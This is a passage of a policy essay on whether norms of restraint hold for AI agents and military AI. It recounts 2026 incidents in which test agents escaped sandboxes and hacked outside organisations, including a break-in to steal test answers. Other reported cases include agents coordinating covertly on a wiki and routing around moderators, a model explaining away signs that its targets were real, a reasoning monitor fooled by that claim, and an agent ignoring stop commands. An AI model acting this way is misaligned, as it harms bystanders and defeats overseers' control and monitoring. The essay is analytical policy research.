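Government orders also complicate the earlier cases, because a company that obeys an order isn't showing informal restraint. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in mid-2026 an American export-control directive made Anthropic suspend access to two newer models for all foreign nationals, which in effect disabled them for every customer. The US government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. In September the framework was still confidential,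 so foreign competitors could hardly rely on American companies to follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish it.

This limit hardly applies to companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone can download the weights and the developer can't take them back. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models.

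Criticism doesn't show which norm exists either, because people object both to releasing dangerous models and to withholding them. Csernatoni and Pawlak find it worrying that a developer judges a general-purpose model too dangerous to release, but they also want the European Union to depend less on American models, which others control access to.

Unlike a public release, a leak may not be visible at once. Access to a restricted model depends on digital keys, which leak easily. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, exposed 1.5 million such keys through one misconfigured database.

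### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. About 60 countries endorsed the same principle in September 2024 at the second REAIM summit, an international meeting on military AI held in Seoul. China declined to endorse the summit's document, but in November Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the principle for the United States and China.

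Russia has made no comparable pledge. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that a launch order could go out even if an attack killed the leadership, but according to former Soviet officers, a crew in a bunker would still have made the final decision.

This limit does best on the first two parts of the test. No nuclear-armed state is known to have given software the power to launch, and the American and Chinese presidents have stated this expectation to each other. There is no evidence on the third part because nobody has reported a breach. The written American commitment has also been inconsistent. The first version of the US Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, included human control over nuclear use, but the final version that November left it out.

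Leaders may give up little by keeping this promise, since few would want to hand such a decision to a machine. There is still some temptation, though, since some players in the crisis game run by Schneider and colleagues favoured automating the launch.

The promise between Biden and Xi also covers only the decision to launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect nuclear command systems to a wider network in which AI sorts and analyses information for commanders. A president who launched missiles because of a false warning from such a system would have kept the promise.

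Other states would struggle to notice a breach. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors measured the neutrons that warheads gave off to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable way to check an AI system, and no instrument can show whether an officer is still free to overrule the software.

### Human control over other weapons

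Many more governments have made promises about weapons in general, but they agree on less. In the final Political Declaration, the United States and more than fifty other states promised to have senior officials oversee military AI. China and Russia did not join, though China supported a call for human oversight at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

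The United Nations talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the experts' final report in September affirmed that international law requires human control and judgement. After Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text, it lost its references to how states design and develop such weapons and to whether they are predictable, reliable and explainable.

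In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that hosts the talks, agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

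Even governments that accept human control disagree about what it requires. The UN draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the 2025 talks, the chair asked whether a person could exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon chose its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Türkiye accepted the wording on the understanding that it set no new standard and did not require constant, direct control, according to a UN transcript.

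Armies have already answered the chair's question in practice. Bode traces their answer to the air defence systems that navies began to automate in the 1960s because people couldn't react fast enough to low-flying missiles. About 89 states now have some kind of air defence system. A person usually supervises but may have only seconds to decide, often without understanding what the machine has detected. Bode links such problems to the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020. Loitering munitions are small aircraft that circle until they find something to hit, so nobody knows the exact target at launch. The ones Bode examined can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours.

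Bode concludes that states have come to accept a reduced form of human control as appropriate without ever deciding to. If this is right, ordinary engineering choices have been weakening the norm of human control for decades, and no accident or retaliation was needed.

The case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, suggests that some expectation of human control survives. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the weapon to attack without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission, though before the report it had advertised the weapon's "autonomous and manual modes". The company evidently thought autonomy would attract customers, but it still saw a need to deny that an autonomous attack had happened. The dispute also shows how hard a breach is to prove, since a strike looks much the same whether or not somebody approved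 it.

### AI agents and attacks on civilian infrastructure

No government has made a specific promise about the fourth limit. The 2015 UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure covers cyber operations in general, and the laws of war protect civilian property from any kind of attack. In December 2025, the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons produced a draft that repeats that protection for autonomous weapons (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025). But the group has mainly discussed weapons such as armed drones, and an agent that sends commands to a power company's computers may fall outside the draft.

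States' conduct so far is little evidence of a norm. No AI agent has carried out a serious attack alone, but until very recently none could have, so this may reflect inability rather than restraint. Hackers have already automated parts of their attacks. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, groups linked to China used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. By Anthropic's account, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

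Victims would notice a power cut but might not know what caused it. On Moltbook, about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for any one account. The UN norm also leaves a gap for unintended damage, so a government whose agent had cut off a city's electricity could say it had ordered the agent only to look around.

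### Company policy, convenience or norm

Sceptics can argue that most of this does not reflect norms. A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes without breaking a promise to anyone. Restricting a powerful model may also protect the company from lawsuits, save scarce computing power and please important customers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". All six signatories are American companies that want the White House's goodwill, so their compliance would reveal little about what they expect from one another.

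The same criticism applies to governments. In May 2026 the US military announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A government adopting AI this quickly has reason to prefer wording that lets it decide how much human control is enough.

The sceptics are largely right about testing and restricted releases, where the law, liability and government pressure explain most of what companies do. But a limit that suits both sides can still last. Neither the British nor the German army much wanted to use gas, and the limit on gas outlived the others. Norms can also begin as habits. Once customers, insurers and rivals rely on a practice, a company that drops it has to explain why, even if it adopted the practice for selfish reasons. The joint statement on cryptography may be an early step of this kind,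 though nobody can tell until one of the two companies would profit by abandoning it.

### How the AI limits compare with the wartime ones

| Limit | Clarity of the line | Whose restraint it needs | Ease of accidental breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first use of gas | Very clear | A few states with stocks | Low, because commanders had to issue the gas |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Poor once the ships carried guns | A few navies | High, because a captain could misjudge a ship |
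| Bombing of cities | Poor, especially at night | A few air forces | Very high |
| Isolating agents under test | Clear | Every developer of capable agents | Very high, because one wrong setting is enough |
| Holding back dangerous models and findings | Poor, because nobody has agreed what is too dangerous | Every leading developer | Moderate, through leaks |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Clear for the launch, poor for AI advice | Nine states | Low for the launch itself |
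| Human control over other force | Poor | Dozens of states | High, because operators have little time |
| No independent AI attacks on infrastructure | Clear about targets, poor about independence | Every state with such agents, and the hackers it tolerates | High, because an agent may exceed its orders |

The nuclear limit most resembles the limit on gas. The others depend on more parties, are easier to breach by mistake, or both. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had a 1 per cent chance of breaching it by mistake each month, the first breach would come after about 17 months on average, compared with about 50 months for two rivals with the same error rate.

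Isolating test agents is as prone to error as night bombing was. But while the stray bombs of August 1940 hit the rival's capital, a stray test agent usually hits a bystander, such as a small company that has no agents to retaliate with. Unless the bystander is a foreign government, the accident doesn't lead to retaliation in the usual way.

Negotiators could make some of the lines clearer. The ICRC (2026) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly. By Schelling's reasoning, "no people" is a better limit than "context-appropriate" control. An essay for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, is less hopeful about legal rules of any kind, arguing that military AI is hard to define, has too many civilian uses, matters too much to competing powers and is too difficult to inspect.

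### Making rules before anyone knows the effects

Several of these limits concern harms that have barely begun, and in 2025 scholars were still debating whether rules made so early do any good. One objection is that the people who draft them guess badly about the future. In 1899 governments banned bombing from balloons for five years, partly because they expected more accurate airships soon. By 1907 aircraft had made bombing look useful, and most major powers let the ban lapse. People are also hard to alarm about something they haven't seen. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American delegate in 1899, opposed a ban on gas shells because nobody had developed them yet, so nobody could prove they were inhumane.

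Supporters of early rules reply that critics judge these rules too soon. In 1868, 19 states banned explosive bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration. The declaration did not cover the expanding "dum-dum" bullets that Britain began making in the 1890s, but other governments used it to argue that dum-dums were illegitimate too, and Britain gave way in 1907. States never ratified the rules on air warfare that lawyers drafted in 1923, yet the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. In 1995 governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle.

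The ban on blinding laser weapons is a poor guide to AI because armies saw little use for them. The rules on air warfare are a closer match, but they didn't protect London or Hamburg from bombing. They mainly gave governments an agreed basis for condemning attacks, and no such basis exists yet for AI agents.

A state that expects a weapon to be useful may still support limits on it. Britain refused to join the balloon ban in 1899 but supported renewing it in 1907 because it feared aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The governments most opposed to binding rules in Geneva are among the leading arms producers, and they may change their minds if they start to fall behind.

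## How governments and companies have responded to accidents by AI agents

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into outsiders' computers during training or tests. The companies neither ordered nor wanted these intrusions, so they were accidents in the same sense as the stray bombs on London. They offer a first test of the feared sequence, which begins when an accident breaches a limit and the injured side retaliates.

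### The Australian Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In the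 email, OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher reporting a flaw might, but did disclose that its model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. He had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to express "extreme concern" and complain that the company took "way too long" to tell the government, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was helping find out which other government systems the agent had reached. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that there may have been three.

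Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the breach "relatively minor" because the files held aggregate statistics and no individual's medical data, as Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports. A taskforce would examine whether anyone had broken Australian law and whether the law was adequate.

Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, describes how Albanese used the breach to argue for global safeguards. The breach strengthened his case for new rules, but he already wanted them. At a press conference in August, before OpenAI had told his government about the breach, he promised national AI laws for early 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*).

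### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Its agents escaped from the test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems between the 11th and the 13th. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

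Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but it did not know whose model the agent was using (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

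OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert on its network led it to investigate. It found stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July, made repairs, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents got out again the next day. One explanation, based on Legro's theory, is that people whose job is to see how well agents can break into things may be slow to find a break-in alarming. But according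 to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, so poor communication alone may explain the missed signs.

In a statement that OpenAI (2026) published with its announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams.

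The political reaction was also mild. On 23 July two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order large developers to shut down their most powerful models. The bill cites the intrusion, but its draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require companies to report only incidents outside structured testing, so OpenAI would not have had to report this one.

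On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice that mentioned both the opportunities and the risks of such AI systems. It did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and three days later it had found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, the model broke into an unrelated company's application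 but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the three companies, and neither had noticed anything.

At first Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and instead called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The first explanation was also more flattering to Anthropic, which had used it to contrast its incidents with OpenAI's.

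Meta and Google had similar accidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute also said it had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the case involving Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anyone who traced the 19 actions to their source would have found an American company's model run by a British government body.

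### How the victims responded

| Accident | Who was harmed | Time to disclosure | How the developer described it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, 19 June | Services Australia | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public | A security vulnerability that a model had found and used | Protest to OpenAI, investigation, taskforce |
| OpenAI agents, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, and holders of accounts on other services | 9 days to Hugging Face, 10 to the public | Unintended by-product of a test, with lessons for alignment | Joint investigation and thanks; a bill in Congress; Australian security advice |
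| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Outside organisations that Anthropic has not named | More than seven months to the public | Misaligned behaviour | No known retaliation |
| Three other Claude models, from April | Three companies, and the owners of systems that installed the package | Three to four months for the earliest | Operational failure, later misaligned behaviour | Two companies worked with Anthropic on repairs |
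| Meta model, public in August | One company | Not established | Misconfiguration in outside testing | No known retaliation |
| Google's Gemini, public in September | Three companies | Not established | Entry into real systems during tests | No known retaliation |

No victim is known to have attacked in return. This is only weak evidence that rivals usually contain accidents, because the known victims were companies and a friendly government, not rivals of the country the agents came from. Australia is an American ally and would gain nothing by breaking into OpenAI's computers. A company that hacked its attacker would probably be committing a crime, and Hugging Face had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a customer.

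Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic reached also didn't know about the intrusions until the developers told them, weeks or months later, and explained what had happened. Their calm is therefore weak evidence of how a government would react if it discovered an unexplained agent in its networks during a crisis.

An accident could affect a rival by chance, as when NotPetya spread to Russia's state oil company. Anthropic has not said who owned the 15 systems that ran its model's package, and people in any country can install software from a public repository.

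Developers disclosed accidents fastest when the victims had already reported them. Hugging Face got an answer within days of its own announcement, while victims who had noticed nothing waited months. Part of that delay passed before the developers themselves knew about the accidents. Anthropic notified companies three days after finding the first three intrusions, but OpenAI waited four weeks after recording the Medicare breach. Australia criticized the delay at least as sharply as the damage.

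OpenAI appears not to have disclosed another episode. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's agents used a German wiki as a message board. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, so researchers think employees probably knew about it. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says that it considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already reported, and that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

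None of the companies defended its agents' intrusions as legitimate, so the norm against letting test agents loose held up reasonably well. There is less evidence of a norm that developers must tell victims promptly, and its absence would matter much more between rivals.

### Orders, malfunctions, hijackings and choices

When a bomber hit the wrong city, the victim had to decide whether the crew had made a mistake or followed orders. With an AI agent, there are more possibilities. Baldoni (2026) writes in *Fighting AI with AI* that investigators must work out whether someone ordered the harmful act, the agent did something unexpected on its own, the system malfunctioned, or an outsider hijacked it.

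These causes can produce the same traces on a victim's network. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) describes a malfunction from February 2026, in which a user told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but not to act. The agent lost that restriction when it condensed its record of the conversation. It then began deleting emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. The mailbox would have looked the same if the user had ordered the deletions.

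Even a developer with complete records can struggle to explain what its agent did. Throughout the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the episode, varying the evidence that the environment was real. When that evidence was stronger, the model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. A monitoring system that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the attack, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

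A foreign government would have none of these records, but it may not need to answer every question before deciding whether to retaliate. That decision depends mostly on whether the rival's leaders wanted the attack. If they didn't, the attack was an accident whether the agent malfunctioned or chose to attack, even if engineers must fix the two problems differently. Hijacking matters more, because a victim that fails to detect it may retaliate against the wrong country.

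A recent American policy makes the first question harder to answer. Baldoni describes a White House memorandum of August 2026 that lets approved companies carry out specified cyber surveillance of foreign criminal groups if the government permits each operation in writing. If an American company's agent is found in a foreign network, the victim has more reason to wonder whether Washington authorised it.

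Saito and colleagues find a related gap in the laws of war. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in fighting. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation if it causes harm in one step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. A volunteer hacker who runs an attack program or approves each step an agent proposes meets this test. A hacker who gives a group of agents a broad goal and leaves them unsupervised may not, because the agents make the decisions that cause the harm. The guidance would then treat the hacker more like a weapons designer than a fighter.

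This matters for restraint, since each side spares the other's civilians partly because it expects both sides to classify people the same way. One objection is that the guidance already counts laying a mine as direct participation, although nobody is present when it explodes. Saito and colleagues answer that the person who lays a mine has already built the important decisions into it. They propose recording how much a person decided before launching an agent, and find that no existing technical governance tool does this.

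### The deliberate campaign of 2025

The main point of comparison is a deliberate espionage campaign by hackers using Claude, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 companies and governments and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again*. Smith (2025) reports that Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI.

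This campaign might have looked to its targets much like the intrusion at Hugging Face, since both involved agents working quickly through somebody else's systems. Anthropic could tell the difference from its records, which showed the hackers' instructions because they were using its service. If the hackers had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, no American company would have held those records.

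The hackers had also told Claude that it was helping to test a company's defences. Less than a year later, several developers reported that genuine tests had led to real break-ins. A state could try to disguise an attack as an accident by telling its agent that the target was part of an exercise and keeping the transcript as evidence of innocence.

Anthropic treats such misuse very differently from accidents by its own agents. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it shared intelligence about them with authorities where appropriate. A company can distinguish misuse by its users from accidents by its own test agents, but two governments on opposite sides of an intrusion may not be able to agree on whether it was an accident.

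### Whether "the agent did it" is a good excuse

The accidents of 2026 make this excuse easier to believe. One agent broke into a foreign government's system while doing routine research, so the idea that another might do the same is hard to dismiss. Several companies have admitted such accidents, even though this somewhat damaged their reputations. Agents also leave detailed records, which a lost bomber crew did not, and the German military excused the gas attack at Jaslo with far less evidence than such records provide. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examine all four cases.

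But because this excuse is often true, it can also make a lie believable. The accused side holds the records and decides which ones to show, and even genuine records can mislead, as the Mythos 5 transcript shows. A government could also give an agent a vague goal, expecting it to go too far, and then truthfully say that it had ordered no attack. Victims may then start holding countries responsible for whatever their agents do, whether or not anyone gave an order.

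In the prisoner's dilemma, with the scores used earlier, the victim can safely forgive up to a third of breaches. If false excuses succeed more often than that, rivals have a reason to attack and blame an AI agent. But if the victim rejects every excuse, it will punish rivals for genuine accidents, so it needs a better way to tell true excuses from false ones.

Hugging Face and OpenAI found one by comparing what each had seen. Both wanted to know what had happened, and neither feared that the other would use the information against it. If Washington and Beijing made the same exchange, they would reveal which intrusions they can detect and how their own agents work, so each might prefer not to prove its excuse even when the excuse is true.

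## Whether AI competitors relax their limits in response to one another

No victim of the AI accidents of 2026 is reported to have struck back, but limits can also fail without retaliation. If one company or government loosens its rules, its competitors may decide that they now lose more than they gain by keeping theirs.

Competitors can also loosen their rules at about the same time for a shared reason, such as a large new customer or a technology that has become cheaper. Timing helps to distinguish this from a response to a competitor, because a company that is responding has to move second. Companies' stated reasons are weaker evidence, since a competitor is a convenient excuse, as the enemy's breaches were for the wartime navies. Internal documents are better evidence. The American navy's memorandum of March 1941 recommended unrestricted submarine warfare nine months before Pearl Harbor,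 when the navy had nothing to retaliate for. Outsiders have few such documents from AI companies.

The most useful comparison would be with a company or state that has no rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article on military competition in AI, describes a case that comes close. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, the US military carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Organisations can evidently cut corners on safety without a foreign competitor.

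### Clauses that let a company follow its competitors

Several AI companies have written down when a competitor's behaviour would let them lower their own safeguards. The most detailed clause is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with a dangerous level of ability in an area such as hacking or biology without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to show that it is.

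Outsiders should notice if OpenAI uses the clause, because of the announcement. But OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using it. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, how much risk other companies' models already create. The clause's conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a release without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a standard.

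*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to competitors' models when assessing risk. The table combines the paper's history of the wording at three companies with the 2026 revisions.

| Company | First framework | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
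| Anthropic | September 2023: might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | October 2024: might lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. February 2026: turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | 2023: no reference to competitors' safeguards | April 2025: added the clause described above |
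| Google | May 2024: no reference to competitors' safeguards | February 2025: its adoption of the protocols might depend on others adopting similar ones. September 2025: dropped that sentence, but could accept weaker security if similar public models had it. April 2026: counts competitors' models and safeguards when deciding whether a release is acceptable |

The reasoning behind these clauses is that protecting one model achieves little if criminals can use an equally capable unprotected one. Google concludes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that releasing its own model probably adds little risk "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations".

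Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only under conditions that are often not met. Criminals may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage by combining two models. The number of people harmed by bad medical advice grows with the number of users, whatever competitors do. If each poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two will escape is nearly 2 per cent.

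A company also has to judge how well its competitors' safeguards work, though competitors keep some of them secret. Suppose two companies each try to match the other, but each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 per cent. After seven adjustments, the safeguards would be less than half as strong as at the start. If each instead aimed for 5 per cent more than it believed the other had, similar to OpenAI's condition, the same decline would take 13 adjustments. Aiming to stay ahead therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it when the error is larger than the margin. OpenAI's promise to share information is more useful than such a margin, if others do the same, because it could reduce the error.

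The clauses are weak evidence that companies have relaxed their limits in response to one another. A company can adopt such a clause and never use it. Most of the wording dates from October 2024 to April 2025. Companies may have copied it from one another, but a shared deadline explains much of the timing, because the companies that made the Seoul promises in 2024 had agreed to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025.

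### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a company citing competitors when it loosened a commitment. It had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they could not. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy removed that promise. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

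A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which each developer would be safer if all of them held back but loses if it holds back alone. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. But Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it loosened its commitment because of what it expected competitors to do, not in response to a particular release. Similarly, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that German interest in gas weapons before they were used in the First World War came partly from fear of what France was developing.

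Anthropic also had reasons other than competition to revise its policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, describe a second problem with the old version. If a model reached a higher danger threshold, Anthropic would have had to add very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to conclude that a model had reached one. The person who led the revision also argued that the highest standards of security were not yet achievable. These reasons seem to fit the explanation that rules fail when they are too burdensome to keep, although competition is part of what makes a pause burdensome.

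Anthropic changed what it promised to do about more capable models, but did not lower any safeguard it already had. The main change was that under the old policy it would begin with strong safeguards and might reduce them if competitors did not match them, while under the new one it begins without the most demanding safeguards and adds them if its competitors have them or if it has a clear lead.

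Two tit-for-tat players who both began with a breach would copy each other's breaches forever. Anthropic's policy is less extreme, because the company keeps some protections whatever others do. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is comparable. But if every developer adopted the same policy and none was sure of its lead, none would have to introduce the most expensive safeguards first.

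The policy also contains a rare statement of what a company would do without a close rival. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a model capable of automating top-level research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it means this, competition is preventing it from making the same promise now. The promise is untested because no company has had such a lead.

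Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. But OpenAI and Google had added their competitor clauses a year earlier, so Anthropic's decision can't have caused those. Google was the first competitor known to have revised its framework after Anthropic's retreat, in April 2026, less than two months later, and it did not simply copy Anthropic. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the revision an improvement overall, mainly because Google added lower warning thresholds and a stronger security standard.

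### Limits on military use

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and joined xAI and the French company Mistral in seeking defence work. OpenAI removed its general ban in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

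The order in which the companies relaxed their limits is consistent with each following the last, but all of them also saw defence ministries as a customer. The ministries wanted the technology, and by then it was good enough to be worth buying. Google's announcement mentioned a global competition for AI leadership, but it meant competition between countries. Without records of the companies' internal discussions, demand from defence ministries is at least as good an explanation as imitation.

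Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence that AI companies do not always relax their limits when a rival is ready to take the business. Competitors without the same objections were available to replace Anthropic, but it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract.

But the limit Anthropic defended may be narrow. During the American campaign against Iran in 2026, a strike reportedly killed around 120 children, and journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's model was involved. Amodei did not know how the military had used it, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. A company can keep such a limit even as the human's role in the decision shrinks, and Bode argues that this role has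 already shrunk in air defence.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The limit on releasing models that are very good at hacking is the best place to look for companies relaxing their limits in response to one another, because several companies developed such models within months of each other.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected defenders |
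| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model, for selected users |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone |
| 26 June | The department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day |
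| By October | Z.ai, a Chinese company, had published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with comparable hacking ability |

By June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that they had used it to find more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 passes requests for help with hacking, and with many topics in biology and chemistry, to an older, weaker model. Anthropic deliberately made the filters too strict rather than too loose, and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests. It also set up monitoring to detect users who collect large numbers of answers to train a copy.

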